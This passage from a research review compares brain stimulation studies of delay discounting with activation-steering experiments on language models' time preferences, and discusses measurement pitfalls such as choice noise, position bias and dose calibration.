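Here m is the multiplier and A is the share of the range in which the model recommended the immediate sum. The multiplier is 1 if the model never recommended the immediate sum, 10 if it did for half of the range, and 100 if it always did. The estimate is coarse because there were only eight ratios: 1, 1.01, 1.1, 1.5, 2, 5, 10 and 100. A model that switched to the later sum at any ratio between 5 and 10 would get a multiplier of about 7.

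At layer 40, the average multiplier over the 12 delays was 8.34 with negative steering (α = −128), 2.67 with no steering and 1.12 with positive steering (α = 128). This means that 100 dollars now was worth as much as 834, 267 or 112 dollars later. With negative, no and positive steering, the model recommended waiting in 36.3, 54.7 and 80.4 percent of its readable answers. One question in eight offered no extra money for waiting, so a sensible adviser would recommend waiting at most 87.5 percent of the time, and positive steering could hardly have gone much further and still produced sensible advice.

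Most of the change came at long delays. At ten years, negative steering led the model to recommend the immediate money in every readable answer, even when the later sum was 100 times larger. The multiplier was therefore recorded as 100, the highest value the test could give, though the true value may be higher. With positive steering, the multiplier at ten years was a little under 1.8, more than 56 times smaller. For comparison, the hyperbola with a human-like k of 0.013 gives a multiplier of about 48 at ten years. The factor of 56 is much larger than the median over all 12 delays, which was 4.9. It also depends on the largest ratio tested, and could have been at most about half as large if that ratio had been 50.

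The table compares the seven layers. Its multipliers come from the runs with random sampling, where the unsteered value was 3.22, so the layer 40 multipliers differ slightly from those above.

| Layer | Gap in long-term choices, with time words | Gap in long-term choices, without time words | Money multiplier, α = −128 | Money multiplier, α = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 23.9 points | 4.6 points | 8.48 | 1.63 |
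| 28 | 25.3 points | 10.2 points | 10.95 | 1.46 |
| 32 | 37.6 points | 11.0 points | 15.20 | 1.10 |
| 36 | 37.5 points | 14.6 points | 12.08 | 1.12 |
| 40 | 28.0 points | 10.0 points | 7.84 | 1.18 |
| 44 | 59.4 points | 36.5 points | 10.08 | 2.36 |
| 48 | 25.7 points | 14.6 points | 15.11 | 2.09 |

Steering moved the multiplier in the intended direction at every layer, which is stronger evidence than the result at any single layer. But layer 44, which worked best for choosing between written answers, worked worst for making the advice about money more patient. A researcher who chooses a layer based on one task may therefore pick a poor one for another.

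Mráz and Shenk regard the money test as their best evidence that the effect generalises. They acknowledge that they used one model, a few prompt templates and no thinking mode. They also note that they did not test whether a plain instruction to think long-term would work as well, so the practical advantage of steering is unknown. They have not shown that the model keeps its unrelated abilities under the strongest steering, or traced the full mechanism that produces its choices.

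### Locating time preference in Qwen3-4B

Rios-Sialer and colleagues wanted to know where time preference arises in a language model before trying to change it. They chose Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 36 layers and is small enough to run on a laptop. It has no thinking mode, which makes it easier to line up corresponding positions across prompts.

One method Rios-Sialer and colleagues used was probing, which means training a simple classifier to detect a concept from a model's activations. They took 300 pairs of short-term and long-term answers without time words, recorded the activation at the end of each answer, and trained a separate probe for each layer. They put both answers to a question in either the training data or the test data, so no probe was tested on a question from its training data. Accuracy rose from about 80 percent at the first layer to 99.2 percent at layer 26, or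 one mistake in 120. When they shuffled the labels at random, accuracy fell to about 50 percent, the level expected by chance. The probe from layer 26 also correctly classified more than 95 percent of answers with time words.

These numbers are less impressive than they look. The first layer has done little to combine the words into a meaning, so 80 percent accuracy there suggests that a probe can get much of the answer from vocabulary alone. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also report that in an earlier version they mistakenly recorded activations at a line break that was identical in every prompt. The best probe still reached about 93 percent there, although they describe the steering vector from that position as essentially noise, so an accurate probe does not guarantee a useful steering vector.

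A probe does not show whether the model uses the information it reads. To test that, Rios-Sialer and colleagues used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. In one example, two prompts both offer 20,000 dollars in 6 months or 500,000 dollars in 10 years, but only the first asks for the greatest benefit within 8 months. The model chooses the 20,000 dollars with this deadline and the 500,000 without it. The researchers run both prompts and record the activations. They then run the second prompt again, replace the output of one component with the output recorded from the first, and calculate how far the answer moves:

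recovery = (y_patched − y_second) / (y_first − y_second)

Here y is the model's score for the sooner option minus its score for the later one, before the model converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose y is 4 with the deadline, −4 without it and −2 after patching. The recovery is then 2 / 8, or 0.25, so the component restored a quarter of the deadline's effect. The researchers also patched in the other direction, from the second prompt into the first, to measure disruption, which is how much of the effect each component could destroy. A component with high recovery is close to sufficient for the effect, and one with high disruption is close to necessary.

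They did this for 71 pairs of prompts. Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, had the largest effect in layer 24, with an average disruption of about 0.56. Attention in layer 21 and the feed-forward parts of layers 31 and 35, which process each token separately, had the next largest effects. In the example with the 8-month deadline, disruption was greatest at the deadline's words, and recovery was greatest near the point where the model writes its choice. This suggests the model holds the deadline in one place and reads it from there when it answers.

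However, both prompts stated a deadline in 57 of the 71 pairs, and only 10 pairs had no deadline in either prompt. A deadline is an instruction about which rewards count, so most of the patching evidence concerns how the model follows that instruction. It provides less information about how steeply the model discounts rewards without a deadline.

Other methods identified some of the same layers. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used gradients to estimate, with little compute, the effect of patching each component. They also patched 160 pairs of prompts that asked whether a goal was short-term or long-term, such as cooking a family dinner or becoming a top chef. Attention in layer 24 stood out in both analyses. They conclude that time preference is localised in layers 17 to 35, but this is a loose localisation because it covers 19 of the model's 36 layers. In the gradient estimates, no single component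 accounted for even 1 percent of the total influence.

These layers also carry information unrelated to time. Probes on layers 19 to 31 detected with about 95 percent accuracy whether a chain of mathematical reasoning contained errors. Rios-Sialer and colleagues acknowledge that the region is probably more general. Similarly, Essex found that disrupting the DLPFC changed people's choices about risk as well as delay.

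### Steering Qwen3-4B

To steer the model, Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a vector from layer 26, where the probe was most accurate, at layers 19 to 27. Their paper describes this vector both as the difference between the average long-term and short-term activations and as the direction the probe learned. The two can point in different directions, so anyone who repeats the experiment needs to find out which one the team used.

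They tested the vector on 20 held-out questions with short-term and long-term answers. Like Mráz and Shenk's second measure, their score was the long-term answer's average log-probability per token minus the short-term answer's. The score was 0.17 without steering and reached 1.39 at layer 22 with α = 50. From this increase of 1.22, they report that steering multiplied the relative odds of the long-term answer by about 3.4 (e^1.22).

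The score is an average per token, so the factor of 3.4 applies to a typical token, not the whole answer. If both answers were eight tokens long, the log-probability gap would grow by 8 × 1.22, or 9.76, and the odds would rise by a factor of about 17,000. Neither factor is enough to work out how many of the 20 answers would have changed, because that also depends on how strongly the model favoured one answer to begin with.

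Adding the vector worked best at layers 19 to 22, where the score reached about 0.7 with α = 20, compared with only 0.40 at layer 26. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that the choice is still forming in the earlier layers and is settled by layer 26, where it is easy to read but hard to change. Their patching results fit this, since layers 21 to 24 contributed most to recovery. Adding the vector earlier may also work better simply because it then passes through more layers that can respond to it.

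In the larger model, Mráz and Shenk's vector was most accurate as a classifier at layer 24 with time words and at layer 32 without them, but it changed choices between written answers most at layer 44, above both. The advice to steer a few layers below the best probing layer therefore rests on one small model.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also had the steered model write answers to 13 open-ended prompts. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated each answer from −10 for extremely short-term to 10 for extremely long-term. At layer 19 with a strength of 50, steering towards the long term raised the average rating by 2.3 points, and steering towards the short term lowered it by 5.7. For one prompt, about what a team should focus on during a major organisational challenge, long-term steering produced advice about resilience and shared purpose, while short-term steering produced advice about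 deadlines and immediate communication.

The forced-choice results cover only positive values of α, so these ratings are the study's only evidence of steering towards the short term. Rios-Sialer and colleagues did not check them against human ratings. They also told Claude to look for time-related keywords, so the ratings could reflect a change in vocabulary rather than a change in outlook.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured discount rates and choices under deadlines only in unsteered models. They did not test the vector on choices between sums of money at different delays, so of the two studies, only Mráz and Shenk's provides evidence that steering changes how a model trades money against time.

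The researchers acknowledge several limits. They studied one model in single exchanges, and their prompts about sums and deadlines were all financial. No human checked which answers counted as short-term or long-term. The vector may also have captured features that merely accompany a long-term outlook. The model seems to represent time along a curve, which a straight vector can follow only over a short distance.

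### Emotions and risk

Researchers have also steered related concepts, such as emotions, which Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). Rios-Sialer and colleagues cite this work as finding that emotion concepts drive a model's behaviour across contexts, and add that it is not yet known whether representations of time do the same.

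Risk is a closer comparison, because researchers can measure it with choices about money. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, built a steering vector from the choices of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They had the model choose between two gambles, each with some chance of paying 0, 50 or 100 dollars. They kept the gamble it chose, replaced the other with a random new one, and repeated this 3,000 times. The model's preferred gambles turn up more often in such a chain, so the chain maps its preferences. They then recorded the model's activations as it judged how attractive each gamble was, and fitted a regression that predicted the preferences from the activations. They used the regression coefficients as the steering vector.

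They compared this vector with two others, one fitted to the sure sums that the model said it would accept in place of each gamble and one made by contrasting words about risk with words about safety. They tested all three on four choices, such as one between an 80 percent chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. Both fitted vectors made the model take more risks with positive steering and fewer with negative steering, while the vector from the word contrast had little effect.

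The test used only four choices, and Zhu and colleagues used the same four to pick the best layer for each vector. Their contrast between single words was also a cruder starting point than the whole answers that Mráz and Shenk contrasted. The result suggests that a vector fitted to a model's own choices can control those choices better, but it does not show that contrastive vectors fail in general. Neither of the 2026 studies on time built a vector from the model's choices between sooner and later rewards.

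## Measuring a preference before and after an intervention

If people take the sooner reward more often after stimulation, or a model does so under steering, they may now be discounting more steeply, choosing less consistently, or favoring whichever option is presented first. All of these changes can produce the same share of sooner choices. Whether an experimenter can tell them apart depends on which choices the experiment offers.

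### The choice rule

Researchers usually describe an inconsistent chooser with a logistic rule, which *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting* combines with the hyperbola:

P(later) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V_later − V_sooner)))

P(later) is the probability of choosing the later reward, and β sets how strongly the difference in value affects the choice. At β = 0 the chooser is equally likely to take either reward, and at a very high β the chooser almost always takes the one worth more. A low β means a lot of choice noise.

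A person with k = 0.013 and β = 0.2 can have 20 dollars now or 30 dollars in 14 days. The later reward is worth 30 / 1.182, or 25.38 dollars, which is 5.38 more than the sooner one. Multiplying by β gives 1.08, and the rule then gives a 75 percent chance of waiting. After an intervention, the person waits only 57 percent of the time. The discount rate k could have risen to 0.029, which would cut the later reward's value to 21.34 dollars, or k could have stayed the same while β fell to 0.05. Both changes predict the same 57 percent, so this item alone can't distinguish them.

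An item on the other side of the indifference point distinguishes a higher k from more noise. If the choice is between 28 dollars now and 30 dollars in 14 days, the original person waits 37 percent of the time. A higher k lowers this to 21 percent. More noise raises it to 47 percent, because noise moves the probability of every choice towards 50 percent.

A third explanation survives both items. The intervention may have pushed the person towards the sooner answer by a fixed amount, whatever the sums and delays. Because the later reward and its delay are the same in both items, a fixed push can imitate the higher k exactly. It takes an item with a different delay to expose it:

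| Choice | Before | k rises to 0.029 | β falls to 0.05 | Fixed push towards "sooner" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dollars now or 30 in 14 days | 75% wait | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| 28 dollars now or 30 in 14 days | 37% wait | 21% | 47% | 21% |
| 28 dollars now or 30 in 1 day | 58% wait | 56% | 52% | 38% |

A steeper discount rate hardly matters over one day, whereas a fixed push matters as much as ever.

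Ballard and colleagues had to rule out noise as the cause of their TMS result, but considered their estimates of the noise parameter too unstable to settle the matter. So they also worked out, for each item, the discount rate at which a person would be indifferent:

k_indifferent = (later amount / sooner amount − 1) / D

The break-even discount rate k for a choice between 20 dollars now and 30 dollars in 14 days is 0.036, and anyone with a lower k should wait. If TMS had made people choose at random, their choices would have depended less on each offer's break-even k. Ballard and colleagues found no sign of that. However, the dependence itself was weak (p = 0.03 for large sums and 0.06 for small ones), so this check could easily have missed a moderate rise in noise.

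The noise in people's choices can change without any intervention. In *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments*, people made choices in a laboratory and in two virtual settings. Their discount rates were very stable, with a test-retest reliability of 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their choices were more consistent in one virtual setting than in the other sessions. *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition* found that discount rates and choice consistency were both stable in people, yet practice made choices more consistent and reduced discounting. In a study that simply compared people before and after stimulation, these effects of practice would be mistaken for effects of the stimulation.

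### What the human experiments measured

Figner and colleagues reported the share of choices for the immediate reward. This measure needs no formula, but the result depends on the items offered. In the example above, the rise in k lowers the share of patient choices by 18 points when the alternative is 20 dollars now. With an alternative of 5 dollars now, the same rise would lower it by only 2 points, from 98 to 96 percent. The share is even harder to interpret when the task adapts to each person's answers. *Individual Differences in Delay Discounting Under Acute Stress* used such a task, with a random starting amount, and the share of immediate choices correlated at 0.61 with the number of choices a person happened to face.

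Other experiments estimate k and analyse its logarithm, because a few very impatient people can dominate an average of k. In *Beta-Band Stimulation of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Through tACS Alters Mental Time Travel*, for example, the immediate reward started at half the later one. After each answer, the computer moved it to the midpoint between the last amount the person had accepted and the last they had refused. Six choices gave one indifference point, and the team repeated this for six delays and three reward sizes.

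This procedure is efficient, but noise in the answers can look like a change in patience. Someone who answered at random would end up, on average, with an indifference point at half the later reward. More noise therefore makes patient people look less patient and impatient people look more patient.

In that experiment, log k was 0.345 higher under stimulation than under sham. That makes k 41 percent higher if the logarithms are natural, or more than twice as high if they are base 10, which the paper uses in another analysis. The p-value was 0.046, but it rose to 0.06 after correction for multiple comparisons and to 0.08 with extra control variables. The paper's highlights list steeper discounting as a finding, while its abstract reports no significant change. Someone tallying positive and negative results could count the study either way.

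Soutschek and colleagues also used the area under the discounting curve, which runs from 0 for someone who gives delayed rewards no value to 1 for someone who doesn't discount at all. It has the advantage that researchers can calculate it directly from indifference points without assuming a hyperbola, but it depends heavily on the longest delay tested. If the curve is a hyperbola and T is the longest delay, the area is:

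area = ln(1 + kT) / (kT)

With k = 0.013, the area is 0.52 when the longest delay is 180 days and 0.08 when it is ten years. Doubling k would reduce the first area by 28 percent and the second by 41 percent.

Putting changes in the share of choices, log k and area on one scale requires the original choices. Even two estimates of k may not be comparable. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* simulated choosers with known parameters for 11 models of intertemporal choice and tested whether fitting each model recovered the right values. Recovery was very good for some models and very bad for others, and it also depended on the set of items. Real people's estimates also differed between sets of items. Measurement may therefore account for some of the disagreement between stimulation studies, but it can't explain why opposite effects appear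 on the same kind of measure.

### How patient unsteered models are

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave four language models the 27-question test from the 1999 study of heroin users. By this measure, the models were far more patient than people without a drug habit, whose discount rate was about 0.013. The rate was 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude. The team did not give the test to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model it steered.

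A second test gave a different result. For each question, the researchers kept the sooner reward and the delay fixed and searched for the later amount at which the model switched, up to 20 times the sooner one. The median k for Qwen3-4B was 0.018, seven times higher than on the questionnaire and slightly above the human figure. Qwen3-8B switched on only 8 of the 27 questions. When Qwen3-4B had to reason before answering, it switched on only 10, and in one case it chose 31 dollars now over 620 dollars in a week. A steering study could report an unusually patient starting point or an ordinary one, depending on the test.

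It is also unclear whose patience these tests measure. Rios-Sialer and colleagues told the models to answer as a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. Mráz and Shenk had their model advise a user. When a model in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) was asked how it had reached its answer, it replied that it had no preferences and had estimated how people commonly choose. A model's account of its own workings is weak evidence, but this one may be accurate. If so, steering could change a model's estimate of how people choose without changing how it plans its own work.

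Findings also differ on whether models discount in an orderly way. *Utility Engineering* (2025) estimated how much future money models treated as equal to $1,000 now. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, and it fitted larger models better than smaller ones. However, the main analysis left out every model whose answers did not form a consistent curve. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), the fitted results for most models did not meet a more basic requirement, that a chooser who discounts should wait more often as the extra money grows and less often as the delay grows. A good hyperbolic fit for GPT-4o is therefore weak evidence that an untested model discounts in an orderly way.

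*EconEvals* (2025) estimates an interest rate only if a model's choices are consistent enough, and reports a reliability score with the estimate. It also includes a competence test in which the prompt gives the interest rate to use. A model that fails this test may be failing at arithmetic, in which case its other answers are poor evidence of how it values time.

### Choices that follow the order of the options

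Rios-Sialer and colleagues used 960 prompts about investments to test the model they steered. One option paid 20,000 dollars in 6 months, and the other paid 100,000, 300,000 or 500,000 dollars in 10 years. Some prompts gave a deadline for receiving the money. When the deadline was one, two or five years, only the 6-month option met it, so the right answer didn't depend on patience.

The model almost always chose by position, so it picked the undeliverable option 47 to 53 percent of the time, about as often as if it had been guessing. When the researchers swapped the order of the options, the model chose the same option in only 6 percent of pairs with a one-year deadline, none with a two-year deadline and 6 percent with a five-year deadline. The size of the reward and the labels (a and b, or x and y) made almost no difference.

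Without a deadline, the same model chose the 10-year option 92 percent of the time when it was listed second and 100 percent when it was listed first. Order mattered much more for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which, also without a deadline, chose the later reward 94 percent of the time when it was listed second and 17 percent when it was listed first. Its overall rate of 55 percent could be mistaken for a balanced preference, so the average alone is not enough.

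The best models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, passed the deadline test, choosing the deliverable option 95 to 100 percent of the time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that the Claude models used a simple cutoff, taking the short-term option under any deadline below ten years. Some models' share of later choices also varied by more than 20 percentage points across eight versions of the scenario. Some versions, for example, cast the chooser as a committee or the head of a household, or stressed long-term thinking.

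### Whether such a model has a preference to steer

There is a reasonable case that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 has a time preference. Without a deadline, it favours the later investment in either order and with either set of labels, and that kind of persistence distinguishes a preference from a habit of answering. People are inconsistent too, and their discount rates change with the size of the reward, yet researchers still speak of their time preferences. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also found that the model's activations distinguish time horizons more finely than its choices do. They see the unstable behaviour as a reason to control time preference explicitly, and suggest that intervening on the activations might recover some of the detail missing from the choices.

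The argument against calling this a preference about time is that such a preference has to involve a trade-off. This model took the 10-year option at nearly the same rate whether it paid 5 or 25 times as much, and with a deadline its choices depended on the order of the options. If the answers don't reflect a stable exchange rate between money and delay, a steering vector can't raise or lower that rate and can only change how often the model gives each answer.

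Each view is right about part of the model's behaviour. The model favours long-term investments by default, and steering could weaken that default, although at 96 percent there is little room to strengthen it. Its choices under a one- to five-year deadline express no preference about time, so a shift in them would not be evidence that steering had changed a preference. Such a shift could even look like an improvement, because a vector that made the model always choose the 6-month option would raise its score on the deadline test from about 50 to 100 percent without making it any more sensitive to the deadline. Researchers should therefore establish which choices are stable before steering, and limit their claims to those.

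### Stated and acted-on preferences

A model that gives the same answer across different wordings may still not act on it. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from what people do. Brain stimulation can also change one without the other, as when Figner's participants changed their choices but not their ratings of the rewards.

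*Alignment Revisited* (2025) applied the distinction to language models by comparing the principles they endorse in general with their decisions in detailed scenarios. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that a decision in a made-up scenario is still hypothetical. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then carry out, or at least begin, the one they chose. By this stricter standard, every choice about money in the steering studies is a stated preference, because the model never waits or receives anything. A closer test of patience would be a game in which the model plays out its choice and can give up points early to earn more later.

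Answer order still affects choices when models carry out the task. Wang and colleagues randomised the order and added a term for it to their statistical model, much like the fixed push in the table above. Several AI models had large position biases. More capable models were less likely to have cyclic preferences, in which they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The correlation between capability and such cycles was −0.67 for questions taken mostly from Quora, and it weakened to −0.60 when the models with the strongest position bias were left out. For work tasks, the correlation was only −0.25 after the same exclusion and no longer significant. Part of the apparent increase in coherence may therefore come from weaker position bias. Wang and colleagues prefer the results with all models included, because they count a choice that depends on order as incoherent whatever its cause.

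Forcing a choice can also create the appearance of a preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values such as privacy and truthfulness, and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". Depending on the model, 48 to 100 percent of the answers were neutral. The team then compared each model's ranking of the values with the ranking implied by its choices in moral dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers to the questions about pairs of values. When models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. This last result often rests on few choices, because the team left neutral answers out of both rankings. The study still suggests that a steering experiment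 should offer a neutral answer in at least one version of its test, because a steering vector may change only choices on which the model had no preference.

### Probabilities, written answers and missing answers

A researcher can read a language model's choice from its written answer or from the probabilities it gives to the two options. Rearranging the choice rule shows how they are related:

ln(P(later) / P(sooner)) = β(V_later − V_sooner)

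The left side is the log-odds of waiting, and a steering vector can change it without changing any choice. If steering lowers the log-odds from 3 to 1.8, the probability of waiting falls from 95 to 86 percent, but a model that always gives its most probable answer still chooses to wait. The same reduction from 0.5 to −0.7 changes the answer. Probabilities are therefore a more sensitive measure than written answers, though written answers show what a user would see. Always taking the most probable answer also hides choice noise, because a preference of 57 percent produces the same output as one of 99 percent.

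When a model reasons before it answers, its reasoning and its final answer can contradict each other. In one of Rios-Sialer and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-4B wrote that it would prefer 14 dollars today, explained why, and then gave "later" as its final answer. Software that reads only the last word would record a patient choice.

Steering can change how many answers fit neither option. In the answers that Mráz and Shenk sampled at layer 44, the share that their software could not assign to either option nearly doubled under the strongest positive steering and fell to 2.4 percent under the strongest negative steering. If steering makes a model's answers unclear mainly on questions where it would otherwise have chosen the sooner option, dropping those answers makes the model look more patient. Their money test at layer 40 had fewer unclear answers, with at most 0.5 percent unreadable and 1.2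 percent "it depends" under the strongest steering in either direction.

### A minimum protocol

These steps would be enough to show that a model's choices about time have changed in the way a changed discount rate predicts:

1. Choose the items, the main measure and the rules for reading answers before looking at any steered output.
2. Include items on both sides of the expected indifference points, with several delays, one of them very short. Simulate choosers with known k and β to check that the items can recover both.
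3. Present every item in both orders, with two sets of labels and at least two wordings. State whether the model is choosing for itself, advising a user or playing a person.
4. Test the unsteered model first. Its choices should survive a change of order, and it should wait more often for more money and less often for longer delays. Rios-Sialer and colleagues set the bar for coherence at 90 percent, which is also a sensible bar for order. Drop any kind of choice that fails.
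5. Run the steered model on the identical prompts. Estimate k, β and a fixed push towards one answer together, and report the raw share of later choices for each item. In people, use a sham session and vary which session comes first, because practice changes both k and β.
6. Record the probabilities of both options as well as the written answer, and report how often they disagree.
7. Count neutral and unreadable answers at every steering strength. Recalculate the effect with all of them assigned to the sooner option in one condition and to the later option in the other, then the reverse. If the effect disappears in either case, the missing answers could explain it.

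## Choosing the dose and checking that it reaches the target

If people discount just as steeply after stimulation as before, the region may have nothing to do with patience, or the stimulation may have been too weak to affect the region. A change in discounting is also ambiguous if researchers don't know how strong the stimulation was in the target region or its neighbours, because a neighbouring region may have caused the change. Choices alone can't resolve either case, so researchers have to check the effects of the stimulation at each step from the device to the choice.

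### Five links from the stimulator to behaviour

Bergmann and Hartwigsen, in *Inferring Causality from Noninvasive Brain Stimulation in Cognitive Neuroscience*, split the usual hypothesis, that stimulating a region changes a behaviour, into five causal links:

1. The stimulator produces an electric field in the brain.
2. The field changes the activity of neurons in the target region.
3. That activity spreads to connected regions.
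4. The altered activity changes a mental process, such as weighing an amount against a delay.
5. The mental process changes behaviour.

A study supports the hypothesis only if all five links hold and nothing else explains the result. Steering has a similar chain, but it is one link shorter because the researcher changes the activations directly rather than through an electric field. The steering strength (α) sets the change at the perturbed layer, and later layers compute with the changed activations. This shifts a decision variable (an internal quantity that determines the choice), and the model gives its answer.

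| Brain stimulation | How researchers know it | Activation steering | How researchers know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulator setting | They set it | Steering strength (α) | They set it |
| Electric field in the cortex | Simulation | No counterpart | – |
| Activity in the target region | Scans or EEG | Activations at the perturbed layer | They read them exactly |
| Activity in connected regions | Scans or EEG | Activations in later layers | They read them exactly |
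| Mental process | Inference from a task | Decision variable | Inference from activations and answers |
| Behaviour | Observation | Answer | Observation |

Even an intervention that reaches its target may leave behaviour unchanged. Bergmann and Hartwigsen describe experiments in which suppressing one region made others more active, and these compensated for the disruption. Later layers of a language model might similarly counteract a steering vector.

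### Why the stimulator setting is not the dose

A TMS machine displays its output as a percentage of its maximum. The electric field weakens exponentially with distance from the coil, so the same setting produces a weaker field in cortex farther from the scalp. The folds of the cortex and the fluid around it also shape the field, and the field's strongest point may not be directly under the coil. In tDCS the skull is a major barrier, and much of the current runs through the scalp or enters the head through openings such as the eye sockets and ear canals.

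Most experimenters adjust TMS to each person's motor threshold, as Ballard and colleagues did when they stimulated the DLPFC at 120 percent of it. But the finger twitch that defines this threshold comes from the motor cortex, and the DLPFC produces no twitch to calibrate against. The motor threshold doesn't even correlate with the setting at which pulses over the visual cortex make people see flashes, according to Numssen, Kuhnke and colleagues (2024), in *Electric-field-based dosing for TMS*. They propose simulating the field in each person's head and choosing the setting that gives the target the same field as the motor cortex receives at threshold:

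I_target = I_motor × (E_motor / E_target)

I_motor is the motor threshold as a stimulator setting, and E_motor and E_target are the simulated fields in the motor cortex and the DLPFC at that setting. If a person's threshold is 40 percent of maximum output, and this produces 60 volts per metre in the motor cortex but 48 in the DLPFC, then producing 60 in the DLPFC takes a setting of 40 × 60 / 48, or 50 percent.

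Numssen and colleagues compared the methods in 18 people. When the output was set by the motor threshold alone, field strength varied widely between regions and between people. In the one participant described in detail, the DLPFC received a weaker field than the motor cortex, and one region needed 146 percent of the motor threshold to match the motor cortex. Depth alone is also a poor guide. An older correction changes the output by 3 percentage points for every millimetre of difference in depth. In this person, the targets lay closer to the scalp than the motor cortex, so the correction lowered the output and left them understimulated.

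Field-based dosing equalises the simulated field by design, so the comparison can't show that it makes experiments more reliable. The dosing method also assumes that DLPFC neurons respond to the same field strength as motor cortex neurons, and that a threshold found with single pulses applies to long pulse trains. Estimates of the field strength needed to make neurons respond range from 35 to 300 volts per metre, depending on the estimation method.

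*Behavioral Validation of Individualized Low-Intensity Transcranial Electrical Stimulation (tES) Protocols* tested individual dosing with weak currents instead of magnetic pulses. Adjusting the current to each person made the electric fields much more alike, but people's performance varied as much as before. However, the ordinary fixed dose of tDCS had not improved learning compared with sham, so there was little effect to make more consistent.

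### Why more stimulation may do less

Raising the current in tDCS can reverse its effect, although early experiments suggested that a stronger current has a larger effect. The review *Optimising transcranial direct current stimulation application for the enhancement of exercise performance* describes one of these experiments, in which the excitability of the motor cortex rose steadily as the current increased from 0.2 to 1 milliampere. It also reports that with the negative electrode over the motor cortex, 1 milliampere reduced excitability as expected, while 2 milliamperes increased it.

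In *Small effects of electric field on motor cortical excitability following anodal tDCS*, Laakso, Tani and colleagues (2024) gave 21 people sham stimulation and four different currents in separate sessions, then measured how strongly a hand muscle responded to a TMS pulse. All four currents increased the response compared with sham, but the largest increase, 36 percent, came at 1 milliampere rather than at 2. When the team modelled the electric field in each person's brain, the response peaked at 0.44 volts per metre and fell beyond that.

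At 1 milliampere, the modelled field ranged from 0.29 to 1.08 volts per metre across people. Since the field is proportional to the current, the person with the weakest field would need about 1.5 milliamperes to reach the average peak and the person with the strongest about 0.4, so giving both 1 milliampere would put them on opposite sides of it. Matching the fields would remove only part of the variation in response, because other differences between people mattered more than the field, and some people's responses shrank whatever the field strength.

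In *Dose–response of tDCS effects on motor learning and cortical excitability* (2025), Hsu, Hadi Jafari and colleagues tested much stronger currents on a larger sample. They had previously found that 4 milliamperes improved the learning of finger movements, and expected higher doses to give clearer effects. In a preregistered, double-blind experiment, 120 people practised a finger sequence while receiving 4 milliamperes, 6 milliamperes or sham stimulation. The dose affected neither learning nor the excitability of the motor cortex. The learning data were about 8 times as likely if the dose had no effect as if it had one, and the excitability data 13 times as likely.

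The muscle response grew by about 19 percent after practice even with sham stimulation. Without a sham group, the team could have mistaken this for an effect of the current.

Laakso's and Hsu's results are compatible if the effect of tDCS peaks at a low dose and has disappeared by 4 milliamperes. The two studies also used different electrode layouts and tasks, so comparing them gives only weak evidence for such a peak. *Frontopolar Cortex Interacts With Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex to Causally Guide Metacognition* found that alternating current applied to the prefrontal cortex improved people's ability to judge their own accuracy at 2 milliamperes and impaired it at 4. The researchers collected the 2-milliampere data only after the stronger current had produced an unexpected result, and they call their explanation speculative. Still, most tDCS studies of patience used a single current of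 1.5 or 2 milliamperes, and one dose can't show whether an effect is rising, falling or absent.

The effects of theta-burst TMS are no more predictable. A review, *Precision in Delivery, Variability in Response*, cites an experiment in which doubling the pulses from 600 to 1,200 reversed the usual effects of both the continuous and intermittent patterns. It also cites pooled data from 430 people in 22 studies, in which the response varied with factors including the muscle, the device and the time of day.

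In *Predicting interindividual response to theta burst stimulation in the lower limb motor*, 27 percent of 48 people responded as expected to the intermittent pattern and 63 percent to the continuous one. Ten people, or 21 percent, responded to both, compared with about 17 percent expected if the two responses were unrelated. Responding to one pattern therefore does little to predict responding to the other.

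A person's response to one session is also a poor guide to their response to the next. In *Assessing the efficacy and reproducibility of four common repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation protocols*, Passera, Fried and colleagues (2026) gave 28 people slow TMS, fast TMS, both theta-burst patterns and sham, each in two sessions at least a month apart. No protocol consistently changed the brain's electrical response to a pulse, the muscle response or the speed of finger tapping. Agreement between a person's two sessions, where 1 is perfect, was below 0.5 on almost every measure and often below zero. An earlier paper on the same people, *Neuromodulatory effects and reproducibility of the most widely used repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation protocols*, found that muscle responses were more reproducible after sham than after any real protocol. A person labelled a "responder" may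 therefore just have had one favourable session.

Only about 20 people per protocol had usable EEG data, so Passera and colleagues could have missed a small average effect. They also stimulated only the motor cortex, but that is where the labels "excitatory" and "inhibitory" come from. If the labels are unreliable there, researchers can't use them to tell whether continuous theta-burst stimulation made Cho's participants more patient by exciting or suppressing the right DLPFC.

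### How large a steering vector is

A steering researcher knows exactly what the perturbed layer receives, but can only judge whether the steering strength α is large by comparing it with the layer's normal activations. In Mráz and Shenk's experiments, the steering vector had a length of one, so α was the length of what they added. The average length of an unsteered activation was 202 at layer 24 and 355 at layer 48. A strength of 128 was therefore 63 percent of the average at layer 24 and 36 percent at layer 48, while a strength of 16 was less than 8 percent at every layer. Mráz and Shenk call the strongest setting "a deliberately large perturbation".

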